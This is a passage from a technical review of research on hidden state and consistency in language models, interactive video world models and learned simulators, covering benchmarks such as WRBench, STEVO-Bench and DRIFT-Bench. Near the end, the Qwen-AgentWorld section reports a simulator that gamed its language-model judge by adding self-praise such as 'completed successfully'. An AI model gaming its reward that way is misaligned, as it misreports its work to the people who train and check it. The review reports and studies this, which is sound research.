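Luo and colleagues describe these changes as drift in an internal belief. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the model may have had no such belief to begin with. Asking a model what it chose adds words to its context, and the answer shows what the model favours after reading them. Shkolnikov uses "deferred commitment" for the error of treating a model's later report of a choice as proof that it had already made that choice.

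The objection follows from how language models run. When the weights are fixed, the tokens so far determine the activations. If every game opens with the same request and the same reply, "DONE", the model is in the same state at that point in every game. If it later names 3 in one game and 7 in another, the difference must have arisen after that point, from new text or random token selection.

Shkolnikov tested this with Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten numbered options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later for its choice, the model spread its answers across the ten options, and repeated questions produced the same kind of changes that Luo and colleagues had seen. When the prompt instead told the model that its secret choice was option 8, the model gave that option about 99.9 per cent of its answer probability, and the changes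 almost disappeared. In a third version, the model picked an option by random sampling and the pick became part of the context. Its later answers matched that pick in about 99 per cent of branches.

Once a choice was in the context, a model would also explain why it had made that choice, even when random sampling had produced it. The explanation is therefore no better evidence of an earlier decision than the report of the choice.

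Identical states rule out a choice that differs from game to game, but a model could still hold the same choice in every game with that opening, like the letter-counting host. The spread of answers is evidence against this, whereas a model that always answered 7 would leave the question open. The models also had no chance to decide in their reasoning, as Gemini did with GALAXY, because a program wrote the "DONE" for them. Shkolnikov disagrees with Luo and colleagues about what the changing answers reveal, but on either account these models were not answering from one fixed item.

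### Looking for a choice in the activations

Huang and colleagues argue that transformers have nowhere to hold unstated information, and that a different design may be necessary. But a transformer can use the activations of earlier tokens when it processes later ones, so a choice could in principle persist there without appearing in the text. To show that this happens, researchers would have to read the choice from the activations before asking about it, and then show that altering it changes the later answers. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on a guessing game. The closest work concerns words that a model is about to write.

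Hanna and Ameisen (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026) gave Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because "accountant" comes after it. In the 14-billion-parameter model, components of the activations that represent "accountant" were already active before the model wrote the article. When the researchers switched such components off, the model became less likely to write "an", so its choice of article depended on a word it had not yet written. Smaller models often wrote "a", but strengthening the same kind of components made several of them more likely to write "an".

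Evidence over longer distances is weaker. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studied rhyming couplets. In the larger models, a probe at the end of the first line could predict the word that would end the second. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this made the second line end with the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, although the probe worked there too. Those models still relied on the last word of the first line. *What's the plan?* (2026) similarly found that changing the activations at that word could steer the rhyme in every model tested, while changing them at the line break worked in only some.

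A successful probe does not prove that a model has settled anything. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, whose later outputs a probe could easily predict even though the model would not need to have planned them. The text also restricts the answer in these experiments, since the description points to "accountant" and the first line determines the rhyme. The same is true in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where Qwen3-4B had to write several lines before giving a verdict on a simple sum. Its preference between "yes" and "no" settled an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict became readable, but arithmetic determined the right answer from the start.

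In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked Qwen models for any number between 1 and 30. In one set of tests, Qwen3-4B gave 17 about 79 per cent of the probability it assigned to the 30 numbers. For one selected prompt, the researchers increased a single activation just before the answer, and the model wrote 15 instead of 17. Both numbers begin with 1, and the edit ended before the model processed that digit. When the model chose the second digit, the text was therefore the same with and without the edit, and only the stored activations differed. This shows that a difference that does not appear in the text can last from one token to the next and change what the model writes, though in Hangman it would have to last for many turns.

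In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers tell a model to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, then measure how closely the model's activations match a pattern associated with that word. Because the prompt names the word, this method can test whether a model holds a word in mind but not whether it chose one. A guessing game, in which the model is asked to pick an item and name it only later, could test both. Researchers would need many different openings, because identical openings produce identical activations. They could train a probe on the activations at the end of the model's first reply to predict which item it will later name, then swap those activations between games. If all the later answers changed to fit the item from the other game, the model would have settled on an item before stating it.

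## Objects and events that leave the camera's view

In an interactive video, whatever is outside the camera's view is like the secret word in Hangman, because later output depends on it but the screen does not show it. Unlike the secret word, the object has usually been visible before the camera turned away, so earlier frames record how it looked.

An interactive video model generates each new frame, or short block of frames, from the user's latest action and the earlier frames it has stored. Duan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LiveWorld*, write this as

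Fₜ = V(F₀, …, Fₜ₋₁, Cₜ)

where Fₜ is the frame at time t, V is the network, and Cₜ is the control input, meaning the camera position and any text prompt. They contrast it with a simulator that first updates a world state W and then draws it:

Wₜ = E(W₀, …, Wₜ₋₁), Fₜ = R(Wₜ, Cₜ)

Here E moves the whole world forward, including the parts outside the camera's view, and R draws what the camera sees. The first formula has no separate step for moving the world forward. If a dog is eating when the camera turns away, the stored frames show it in mid-bite, and nothing updates them. When the camera returns, the network could still infer that the dog has had time to finish, but it would have to do so while drawing the frame.

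Even the record of how things looked may not last. Oasis, a 2024 imitation of Minecraft, generated each frame from the previous one, and a frame full of sky contains almost no information about the land below. Willison (2024) noted in *Genie 2* that Oasis produced a new world whenever the player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground.

Researchers usually have to judge such systems by the frames they generate, because there is no table of objects to inspect. In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) checked 163 papers presenting world models and found only six systems that let a user query an object's state or a physical parameter during a run.

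### What a return can show

Turning a camera away and back can test whether the room looks the same as before, whether objects that nothing has moved are still there, and whether an event that was under way continued while out of view. A model that stored its frames perfectly and replayed them would pass the first test, and the second for objects at rest. It would fail the third, because a burning candle would reappear at the same height. Each frame of the candle would look plausible, but the run would be inconsistent, since no rule of the scene stops a candle burning when the camera turns away.

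*MIND* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests the first demand, using 250 videos recorded in a game engine. A model receives the opening of a recording and the actions that follow, and the researchers score the frames it generates by their average squared difference from the recorded ones. In another test, the model moves along a path and then retraces it, and the researchers compare the frames from the two directions. Keeping a window of earlier frames reduced the error of their own model, MIND-World, from 0.1091 to 0.1035 (about 5 per cent) in first-person scenes and from 0.1066 to 0.1042 (about 2 per cent) in third-person scenes.

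The study covers only one other model, Matrix-Game 2.0. The retracing test is also weak because a model that stood still whatever the command would get a perfect score. On one path, Matrix-Game 2.0 did stand still when the command was to move left, and it had the lowest retracing error in the first-person scenes.

### A cat, a bed and a turning camera

*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies WRBench, the most detailed test of unseen events, to 23 video models. In the paper's main example, the first frame shows a cat on a bedroom floor, and the prompt describes the cat jumping onto the bed. The camera turns away, and when it turns back, the cat should be on the bed.

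In practice, the cat may still be on the floor, or it may have vanished or split in two. It may also slide along with the camera and never leave the picture. A single score for the last frame would not show whether the world stopped or the camera never turned. Lu and colleagues therefore treat camera movement as an experimental intervention, keeping the opening scene and the event fixed and changing only what the camera can see.

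They used 25 kinds of scene and four kinds of event, in which an object moves, changes where it is (by folding or tipping over, for example), does both or does neither. The 23 models produced 9,600 videos, which went through a chain of six measures:

1. Camera precision: if the model accepts an exact camera path, does the video follow it?
2. Camera alignment: if the model accepts only text, does the camera turn the way the text asks?
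3. Visual integrity: are the frames free of cuts, collapsing shapes and objects that change identity?
4. Visible consistency: while the cat is in view, are its position and state right?
5. Return support: does the cat leave the view, come back and appear clearly enough to judge?
6. Returned consistency: is the cat then in the right position and state?

The fourth and sixth measures each have one score for position and one for state. The sixth applies only to the 2,073 of the 9,600 videos (about 22 per cent) that pass the fifth. Some of the others could not have passed because their camera was fixed by design.

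### How to read the scores

Qwen-3.5-9B, a language model that also accepts video, scores consistency by answering yes-or-no questions about each video. The benchmark takes the probability p that the model gives to "yes" and scores the question p if "yes" is correct or 1 − p if "no" is correct. For example, if the cat should be on the bed, and the model gives a probability of 0.7 that it is there and 0.4 that it is still on the floor, the video's score is the average of 0.7 and 0.6, which is 0.65.

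A model can therefore score 0.62 because the judge slightly favoured the right answer for every video, or because it rated every video with certainty, most as right and the rest as wrong. The score alone does not show that 62 per cent of the model's returning objects were right.

To check the judge, the researchers collected 2,547 human verdicts, in which people chose the better of two videos on a single measure. People agreed closely on the state of returned objects (0.937, where 1 is perfect agreement). The correlation between their choices and the judge's scores was 0.66, and the judge gave a clearly higher score to the video people rejected in only 8 of 136 pairs. For objects that stayed in view, the correlation was 0.48. The judge is therefore a fair guide to which of two returns is better, but comparisons between pairs cannot establish how good a score of 0.62 is.

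The measure also combines faithfulness to the prompt with consistency. If a cat jumped onto the bed and down again while out of view, the scene would still be consistent, but the output would lose points because the cat is on the bed in the prompt.

### What came back

The table shows nine of the 23 models. The first column of figures is the share of each model's videos in which the object left view and returned in a form that could be judged.

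| Model | Judgeable returns | State while visible | State on return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen3C | 73.0% | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| InSpatio World 14B | 62.3% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| LiveWorld | 39.6% | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| HyDRA | 33.2% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Wan-Fun 2.1, 14B | 18.2% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Wan-Fun 2.1, 1.3B | 13.8% | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| LingBot-World (action version) | 6.4% | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 6.3% | 0.76 | 0.64 |
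| WanX 2.1 Turbo | 1.0% | 0.65 | 0.78 |

Many models rarely bring the object back into view. Hailuo and the other commercial services that accept only text tend to keep the object on screen, so they are seldom tested on its return. The highest score on return, 0.78, is based on 1 per cent of one model's videos. Models that receive a source video or a stored map of the scene bring the object back much more often, but they score no better when it returns.

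Lu and colleagues conclude that an object returning to view is usually in the state it was in when the camera last showed it. The evidence comes from looking at the videos, some of which instead show objects that were erased or duplicated. The scores alone are not enough to support the conclusion, because a cat frozen on the floor and a cat that has turned into two both lose points.

The researchers also report that image quality and correctness while visible only weakly predict correctness on return. Correlations calculated from their table support this for image quality but not for correctness while visible. Across the 23 models, the correlation between visual integrity and state on return is about 0.35. Models that portray an event well in view also tend to score better on it after a return, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.79.

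The models had more difficulty with changes in place than with relocation. Adding a change in place to an event lowered the score for state on return by 0.068, while adding a movement raised it by 0.038. Gen3C, which builds a three-dimensional record from a source video, scored 0.71 on returned objects that had moved and 0.56 on those that had changed in place. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model can track a moving object's new position against the still background, whereas a folded towel has only its new shape. Some of the difficulty arises before the camera turns, since a change in place lowered the score for visible position by 0.114. The score for visible state fell by 0.031, less than half the 0.068 fall on return, so being out of view probably adds to the problem.

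Larger models did not score higher for state. In Wan-Fun 2.1, a version of the Wan video model with camera control, the 14-billion-parameter model had a larger share of judgeable returns than the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but its score for state was lower, at 0.62 against 0.66. In Wan-Fun 2.2, the larger model scored 0.65 and the smaller one 0.66. These differences are small, and the models were judged on different sets of returns. The counts given for LingBot-World imply about 500 videos per model, or roughly 70 returns for the small 2.1 model and 90 for the large one. The result is reasonable evidence that size alone does not solve the problem, but the evidence that larger models do worse is weak.

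In six of the table's nine rows, the state score is higher on return than while visible. Hiding an object is unlikely to improve its score, so the difference probably arises because the two columns cover different videos. Only some videos include a return to judge. To measure the effect of hiding, researchers have to compare the same kind of event with and without an interruption.

### The same event, watched and hidden

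*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) made this comparison with the STEVO-Bench benchmark. Its 225 tasks start a process, such as water filling a glass or a match burning, then interrupt the view. For models without camera control, the prompt describes a piece of cardboard blocking the camera or the light turning off. For the others, the camera turns away and back. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judges whether the process advanced, whether it was physically plausible and whether the scene stayed coherent. A video succeeds only if it passes all three checks. Videos in which the process never started or the view was never blocked do not count.

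In videos by Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro, the process advanced 84.6 per cent of the time when it was shown in full, but 17.4 per cent of the time when the view was interrupted. The success rate fell from 46.2 to 12.4 per cent. The study's main results give lower success rates for hidden processes, 8.7 per cent for Veo 3 and 8.1 per cent for Sora 2 Pro, so the comparison may have used a different set of tasks. The models could generate many of these processes but usually failed to continue them out of view. In one example, an air mattress with an open valve stopped deflating when the light went out.

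Models with camera control did worse, and none of the four that the researchers scored succeeded in any case. HY-WorldPlay never advanced a process, but it passed the coherence check 88.2 per cent of the time because a frozen scene is easy to keep coherent. Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, advanced the process in 2.9 per cent of cases and stayed coherent in 27.3 per cent. When Genie 3 and LingBot-World showed an event unfolding, the camera sometimes did not turn as the user commanded. During a rocket launch, for example, it tilted up to follow the rocket while the user was steering it to the right.

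Ma and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause. To get varied camera movements, developers often train on computer-generated tours of static scenes, which may teach a model that the world stands still while the camera moves. Better memory does not obviously help. VMem, a model with a dedicated memory, reproduced the first frame accurately, but the object was unchanged when it came back into view.

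These results match WRBench's findings on frozen events. STEVO-Bench's success rates, below 10 per cent, look much worse than WRBench's scores of about 0.6, mostly because the two benchmarks use different scales. STEVO-Bench counts a video as a success only if it passes every check, while WRBench averages probabilities and includes events in which nothing changes.

A model might also freeze events because the relevant frames are no longer in its context. *World Observer* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2026) ruled out this explanation by testing clips of 77 frames, which fit entirely in a model's context. Existing models still failed in four ways. An object could stay in the same place in the picture as the camera turned, disappear for good, return frozen, or return in a plausible state that did not follow from what it had been doing.

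Choi and colleagues argue that judge models mostly rate how plausible a video looks, so they measured movement instead. Their program locates each object in three dimensions before it leaves the camera's view and after it returns. One score tests faithfulness by comparing the object's unseen movement with the true movement. Another compares the unseen movement with the object's movement before it left. This is closer to a test of consistency, though a real car may brake or turn while out of view.

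Their own system generates a 360-degree panorama alongside the user's ordinary view, so an object that leaves that view is still visible in the panorama. On synthetic street scenes, generating the panorama raised the score for agreement with the true movement from 0.39 to 0.53. But it lowered, from 0.67 to 0.58, the score for whether objects left and returned when they should.

### LiveWorld on two benchmarks

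Duan and colleagues built LiveWorld to simulate unseen events separately. When a person or animal leaves the view, the system keeps generating a local video of it and inserts the result when the camera returns. On their own benchmark, LiveBench, LiveWorld's events matched the script 59 per cent of the time on the first return and 55 per cent on the second, as scored by a judge model. The best of three rival models scored 20 and 15 per cent. Without the simulation of unseen events, LiveWorld scored 19 per cent on the first return.

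On WRBench, however, LiveWorld ranked seventeenth of 23 for state on return, scoring 0.60, although several models above it had very few returns. Lu and colleagues observed that its subject was sometimes duplicated on return. One likely reason for the difference is that LiveBench provides a script for every step, so the background simulation receives a description of what should happen next. One of LiveBench's geometric measures also favours LiveWorld, because it compares each model's objects with positions predicted by LiveWorld's own background simulation. The removal experiment is better evidence because it compares two versions of the same system. It shows that simulating unseen events separately can help when a script describes them.

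### Nine rounds of instructions

Most of these tests involve one or two returns in a short video. *World Reasoning Arena* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead gave eight models nine instructions in a row, starting from the same images, and scored each round on how well the content matched the instructions and how stable the visual style was. WAN 2.1's score fell from about 90 per cent in the first round to about 30 per cent in the ninth. MiniMax, Cosmos 1 and Gen-3 were below 60 per cent after the seventh.

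PAN, a world model that predicts the next state with a language model and then draws it, had a flatter curve. It did not lead in the first rounds, but it scored highest from about the third round onwards. The researchers credit a training method that makes PAN's neighbouring frames agree with each other. They also built PAN, and they chose a summary score that rewards stability:

s₁ · exp(−λ · average of |sₜ − s₁|)

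where sₜ is the score in round t and λ sets the size of the penalty. On this measure, PAN scored 64.1, Kling and Cosmos 2 scored 59.2, and WAN 2.1 scored 35.8.

These curves measure something different from WRBench. A model that lost the cat but kept the bedroom's colours and furniture might lose few points for content and none for style. A frozen event would also barely lower the scores unless an instruction mentioned it. The decline does suggest that results from short clips overstate how well a model would do in a long session. LiveBench also suggests this, since all the models scored lower on the second return than on the first.

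### Genie 3 and Genie 4

Google DeepMind has described the consistency of its Genie interactive video models mainly by how long it lasts. The company reported that Genie 2 could redraw parts of a world that had left the view and keep a world consistent for up to a minute (Google DeepMind, 2024). The NeurIPS abstract *Genie 3* credits the next version with "consistency for minutes of continuous interaction" at 24 frames per second. These claims are compatible with Genie 3's zero success rate on STEVO-Bench, because a system can redraw a street correctly for minutes even if a candle in it stops burning whenever the camera turns away.

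Google announced Genie 4 on 28 October 2026. Only selected testers could use it at first, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026). Subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan began to get access on 18 November (*Genie 4 is now available*, gen-ai.news, 2026).

Google DeepMind's product page *Genie 4* states that visual details and object permanence "can shift or drift over time". The drift is more noticeable in longer sessions, after several complicated prompted changes, or when the user moves around the scene. The page limits sessions to "around a minute of continuous interaction". This figure is not directly comparable with the "minutes" given for Genie 3, which describe how long a world stays consistent.

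Genie 4 also works with Google's Gemini language models, which interpret prompts and plan events. In a robotics demonstration, Gemini writes a step-by-step plan and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions while Genie 4 generates the scene. Captions like these could in principle give the video model information that its stored frames cannot, such as that an unseen event has finished. Nobody appears to have published WRBench or STEVO-Bench results for Genie 4, so it is unknown whether it would correctly show the result of an event that finished out of view.

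## Error growth in long simulated runs and its effect on planning

If a simulator gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). With one error per thousand steps, the figure rises to 90 per cent. Small differences in single-step accuracy therefore matter greatly over a long run, such as the nine rounds of instructions over which several video models' scores fell.

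The calculation assumes that the risk of error is the same at every step and that a single mistake spoils the run. Real simulators often violate both assumptions, because a mistake can make later mistakes more likely or disappear without affecting anything.

### When errors grow and when they fade

A mistake early in a rollout can lead a model into situations that its training data did not cover, where it makes more mistakes. Forced detours had this effect on the taxi networks. For a measured quantity such as a ball's position, suppose that each step adds a new error of at most ε and multiplies the existing error by L. After n steps, the total error is at most

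ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

After 100 steps, this comes to 100ε if L is 1, about 138,000ε if L is 1.1, and just under 10ε if L is 0.9. The value of L depends partly on the environment. A ball that rolls into a bowl comes to rest at the bottom wherever it started, so early errors fade. On a narrow ridge, a tiny error in the ball's position can change which side it falls on.

Errors about the facts of a story can also fade, because later events overwrite them. If a simulator records Ana in the wrong place and she then walks into the study, its record of her position is right again. If at each step a correct fact has a 1 per cent chance of becoming wrong and a wrong one has a 10 per cent chance of being corrected, the fact will be wrong about 9 per cent of the time over a long run, however many steps the run has. Some corrections introduce a new inconsistency, though. If the key reappears in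 Ana's hand without any event that put it there, the run is faithful again, but it now contains a change with no cause.

*World Agent* measured error growth with and without correction. In one part of the benchmark, a program computes exactly how a small world evolves, and a language model predicts which parts of the state will change and to what values. The score (F1) penalizes both missed changes and false ones, and 1 is perfect. When the models had the full rules but no feedback, the average score fell from 0.68 early in a run to 0.44 late in it. With only a brief description of the rules, it fell from 0.27 to 0.04. In another version, where the models had the brief description but saw the true changes after each prediction, it fell only slightly, from 0.43 to 0.39.

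An agent choosing between plans has to compare their predicted results before it acts, so feedback arrives too late to help it choose. In the benchmark, the models also had to predict the state of the world 48 time units into a proposed plan. The average score was around 0.15, and the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 0.225.

### How a planner finds a model's mistakes

A planner that searches for a good result makes the problem worse, because it favors plans that the model's errors make look better than they are. Suppose that Ana has lost the key and a planner is looking for another way to open the box. Its model wrongly predicts success for 1 per cent of the plans that would fail. If the planner tries 200 plans and none of them would work, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one appears to work (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). The planner will then choose a plan that fails, and the more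 plans it tries, the more likely this becomes.

Reinforcement learning gradually adjusts an agent's policy, the rule by which the agent chooses actions, to earn more reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent does some or all of its practice inside a learned model of the environment, so the adjustments can also favour actions whose reward the model overestimates.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, calculated how far a policy's real reward η could fall below its reward η̂ in the model:

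η ≥ η̂ − 2γr(εₘ + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² − 4rε_π/(1 − γ)

Here r is the largest reward for one step, εₘ is the model's error in predicting one step, and ε_π measures how much the policy has changed since it collected the data. The discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight, so 1/(1 − γ) acts as the length of the run. This length is squared because an error at one step can make all later steps wrong. With γ = 0.99, an error of 1 per cent, an unchanged policy and rewards between 0 and 1, the formula allows a loss of up to 198. This guarantees nothing, because the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100 under any policy.

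Janner and colleagues used many short rollouts instead of a few long ones. Each rollout starts from a state the agent has visited and continues in the model for only k steps, so the model's error enters the formula as kεₘ/(1 − γ), where 1 − γ is no longer squared. Even this version of the formula gave its best result at k = 0, which means not using the model at all. They then measured how well their models predicted the results of new policies. The predictions were better than assumed in the formula, and the corrected formula gave its best result with short rollouts when the model's error was low enough. They also trained several networks and picked one at random for each prediction, which makes it harder for a policy to exploit the errors of any one network. The method learned faster than earlier model-based methods and eventually performed as well as the best methods that use no model.

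Short rollouts are still standard advice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that training data often contains 5 to 20 times as many simulated steps as real ones, but that the real steps remain essential for checking the model's bias. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two later refinements. In one, rollout length depends on the model's uncertainty. In the other, the model predicts a whole stretch of states at once, so it does not have to feed each prediction back into itself. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, still list compounding prediction errors among the field's persistent challenges.

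### Replaying simulated actions in the real environment

Language models can now simulate whole environments in text. An agent, which is usually another language model, sends an action such as "open drawer 2", and the simulator writes what happens. To test such simulators, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measured an agent's success in three ways:

- Real is the agent's success rate in the real environment.
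- WM is its success rate in the simulator.
- W2R is the success rate when a program takes the actions that the agent chose in the simulator and repeats them in the real environment.

The consistency ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions (W2R) divided by the agent's normal success rate (Real). It should be close to 1 if the simulator responds as the real environment would. Despite its name, the ratio measures faithfulness to the real environment, so even a perfectly consistent simulator will score badly if it applies the wrong rules.

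The test is strict in one respect, since the replayed agent cannot react when the real environment rejects a command. But it can also overrate a simulator, because it compares overall success rates and not results on individual tasks. For example, GPT-4o-mini had a perfect ratio of 1.00 in one environment, where it completed only 7.7 per cent of tasks in each of the three conditions.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on tens of thousands of recorded runs from each environment. The table gives average results for seven agents.

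| Environment | Next response exactly right | Real | WM | W2R | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

The figures in the second column cannot simply be put into the formula for independent errors. In TextWorld, a correct response was counted as wrong if its wording differed, so a simulator scored as 71 per cent accurate could still support long runs. In SciWorld, an accuracy of 98.6 per cent would give a 66 per cent chance of a flawless 30-step run if errors were independent, but the ratio of 0.91 suggests that many of the errors had no effect on the task.

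WebShop is harder to simulate because the simulator does not have the shop's catalogue, so it has to invent search results. An agent may then try to buy a product that the real shop does not sell. When each simulated run started with real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

The ratio also depends on the agent. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini completed every task in the simulator but only 69 per cent on replay. Li and colleagues attribute this to training the simulator on runs from GPT-4o, since weaker agents take actions that GPT-4o would not. In a smaller experiment in SciWorld, they replaced those runs with the same number from four different agents. GPT-4o-mini's ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81, even though it was not one of the four. Varied training data had also helped the taxi networks.

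### The tissue box that never reached the table

Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, applied the replay test to language models with no special training as simulators. In one condition, they simply prompted a model to act as the environment. In the other, they used their own system, Trace2Env, which relies on recordings of earlier runs and an explicit state. In the real environments, the agent completed 93 per cent of ALFWorld tasks and 85 per cent of SciWorld tasks.

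| Environment | Simulator | Success in simulator | Success on replay | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Prompted model | 97% | 3% | 0.03 |
| ALFWorld | Trace2Env | 88% | 85% | 0.91 |
| SciWorld | Prompted model | 92.5% | 45% | 0.53 |
| SciWorld | Trace2Env | 87.5% | 60% | 0.71 |

In ALFWorld, the prompted model made the agent look slightly better than it was, although almost none of the action sequences worked. In one task, for example, the agent had to find two tissue boxes and put them on a coffee table. By turn 17 it was holding box 2.

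| Turn | Agent's action | Prompted simulator | Real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Put box 2 on the coffee table | Box 2 is on the table | Nothing happens |
| 19 | Take box 3 from the dresser | The agent picks up box 3 | Nothing happens, because the agent is still holding box 2 |
| 21 | Put box 3 on the coffee table | Box 3 is on the table and the task is complete | Nothing happens |

ALFWorld does not accept this "put" command. The valid command is "move tissuebox 2 to coffeetable 1". The simulator accepted "put", which freed the agent's hands to pick up the other box, and then accepted the same command again. The simulated run is internally consistent, so someone who read only that run would find nothing wrong with it. Similarly, if a simulator let Ana open the locked box without the key, she could take out what was inside, carry it to the kitchen and hide it there, and each later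 step would be consistent with the one before. If these actions were replayed in the real environment, the box would stay shut and all the later steps would fail.

In Trace2Env's version of the task, the agent tried "put" and nothing happened. It checked what it was carrying, asked for help, found the "move" command in the list and finished the task at turn 29. The same actions completed the task in the real environment.

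Trace2Env first has a language model read recordings of earlier runs (40 for ALFWorld) and compile a "worldbook", which then stays fixed. The worldbook contains the possible actions, the facts that can change, general rules with references to the recordings that support them, and the recorded responses. During a simulation, the system keeps a separate record of what is true in the current run and what has happened so far. For each action, a language model consults the worldbook and this record, then proposes a response and a list of changes to the state. A program tries the changes on a copy of the state and discards any that fail its checks. The system treats a fact missing from the state as unknown, not as false.

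The ALFWorld result probably exaggerates how badly prompted models keep track of state. The prompted simulator had no recordings to learn ALFWorld's commands from, and many of the tasks end with putting an object somewhere. Accepting "put" could therefore ruin a large share of the replays, even if the simulator never lost track of anything.

Long and colleagues' tests of single responses in seven other environments also suggest that most of the gain comes from knowledge of the environment. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the simulator, plain prompting averaged 69.5 out of 100. Adding the worldbook to the prompt raised the average to 74.4, keeping an explicit state without the worldbook raised it to 70.8, and using the full system raised it to 75.9. But these tests supply the true history before each response, so they may understate how much an explicit state helps over a long run.

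### Remembering earlier changes

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen team, describes language models trained to simulate seven kinds of computer environment, including command lines, web pages and phone apps. The researchers also tested whether simulators keep track of earlier changes. They looked for points in real recordings where the correct response depends on an earlier event, such as when an agent reads a file it wrote or looks up a database record it changed. A program then checked whether the simulated response took the change into account, and a language model screened out wrong answers that the program might accept. The table shows the percentage of responses that passed in four of the environments.

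| Simulator | Software tools | Web search | Command line | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 63.4 | 53.7 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0 | 80.9 | 56.1 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 68.0 | 67.2 | 42.7 | 31.7 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 78.0 | 61.8 | 51.2 | 57.1 |

The last two rows show the effect of training a model specifically to simulate environments. This training helped in three of the four environments, most in programming, but made the model slightly worse at simulating web search. On the command line, even in the best result, more than two in five responses failed to reflect an earlier change. The researchers chose test moments that depend on memory, so the failure rate for ordinary responses should be lower. Each test also uses a real history, whereas the history in a rollout would include the simulator's own earlier mistakes.

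Consistency also took longer to learn than style. During the last stage of training for the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model, format scores made 90 per cent of their total improvement within 90 steps, while consistency scores took about 250. This stage used reinforcement learning, with another language model as the main judge of the responses. The simulator learned to exploit the judge by adding self-praise to its output, such as the claim that an operation had "completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". To counter this, the researchers based part of the reward on programs that check whether a response is correct.

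In the other part of *World Agent*, a story arrives in instalments and the model has to make its events happen in the world state. Before any model ran, the researchers fixed the events each instalment requires, including unstated ones, and the required relations between them. In one example, a courier brings a card to a gate and a guard uses it to open the gate. The gate may end up open even if the model never had the courier hand over the card. A check of the final state would miss this, so the benchmark scores the events and the relations between them separately, and a model cannot repair an earlier failure later.

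Most models scored between 0.69 and 0.75 for events and between 0.51 and 0.63 for relations. The best, Qwen 3.8 Max, scored 0.81 and 0.74. On average, the models satisfied 68 per cent of the causal requirements when given a world with all its objects and rules, but only 36 per cent when given just a map and required to build the rest. A language model matches the recorded actions to the required events, so some of the failures may be matching errors.

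### Satisfiable notes, wrong answers

A system can also keep a consistent record of what it has accepted and still give an answer that conflicts with it. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) introduced DRIFT-Bench to separate these errors from contradictions in the record itself. Its 816 test problems are logic grids, schedules and seating plans. Each problem runs for four to ten turns. A user adds one to three constraints at a time (for example, Bob is not available on Tuesday), and the model must give a complete solution after every turn.

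The system copies each constraint into a list called a ledger. Let Lₜ be the ledger after turn t and Aₜ the model's answer. A logic program called Z3 then distinguishes two kinds of failure:

- contradiction: no possible answer satisfies everything in Lₜ;
- satisfiable drift: some answer satisfies Lₜ, but Aₜ does not.

If the system found a problem, it described the problem to the model and allowed up to two retries. This improved accuracy for all four models tested, but 98 to 100 per cent of the remaining errors were satisfiable drift. gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, produced 2,115 such errors and two contradictions.

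This result is less surprising given how Kawada built the benchmark. The generator accepts new constraints only if the whole set still has a solution, so a ledger that copies the user's constraints correctly can never contradict itself. The system's output as a whole can still be inconsistent, for example if it accepts that Bob is not available on Tuesday and then schedules him for Tuesday. The result therefore shows that checking only the stored record would miss nearly all of the models' errors, not that the models rarely contradict themselves.

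Difficulty in solving the puzzles seems to explain these errors better than Kawada's conclusion that the models "forget" earlier commitments, since the ledger was in the prompt when the errors occurred. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b was 87 per cent on schedules and 36 per cent on seating plans, where moving one person can break several other constraints. Retries also did little to fix answers that conflicted with the ledger, with Qwen3-8B eventually answering correctly after 4 per cent of such conflicts and gpt-oss-20b after 33 per cent. The feedback did not identify the constraint that the answer had broken.

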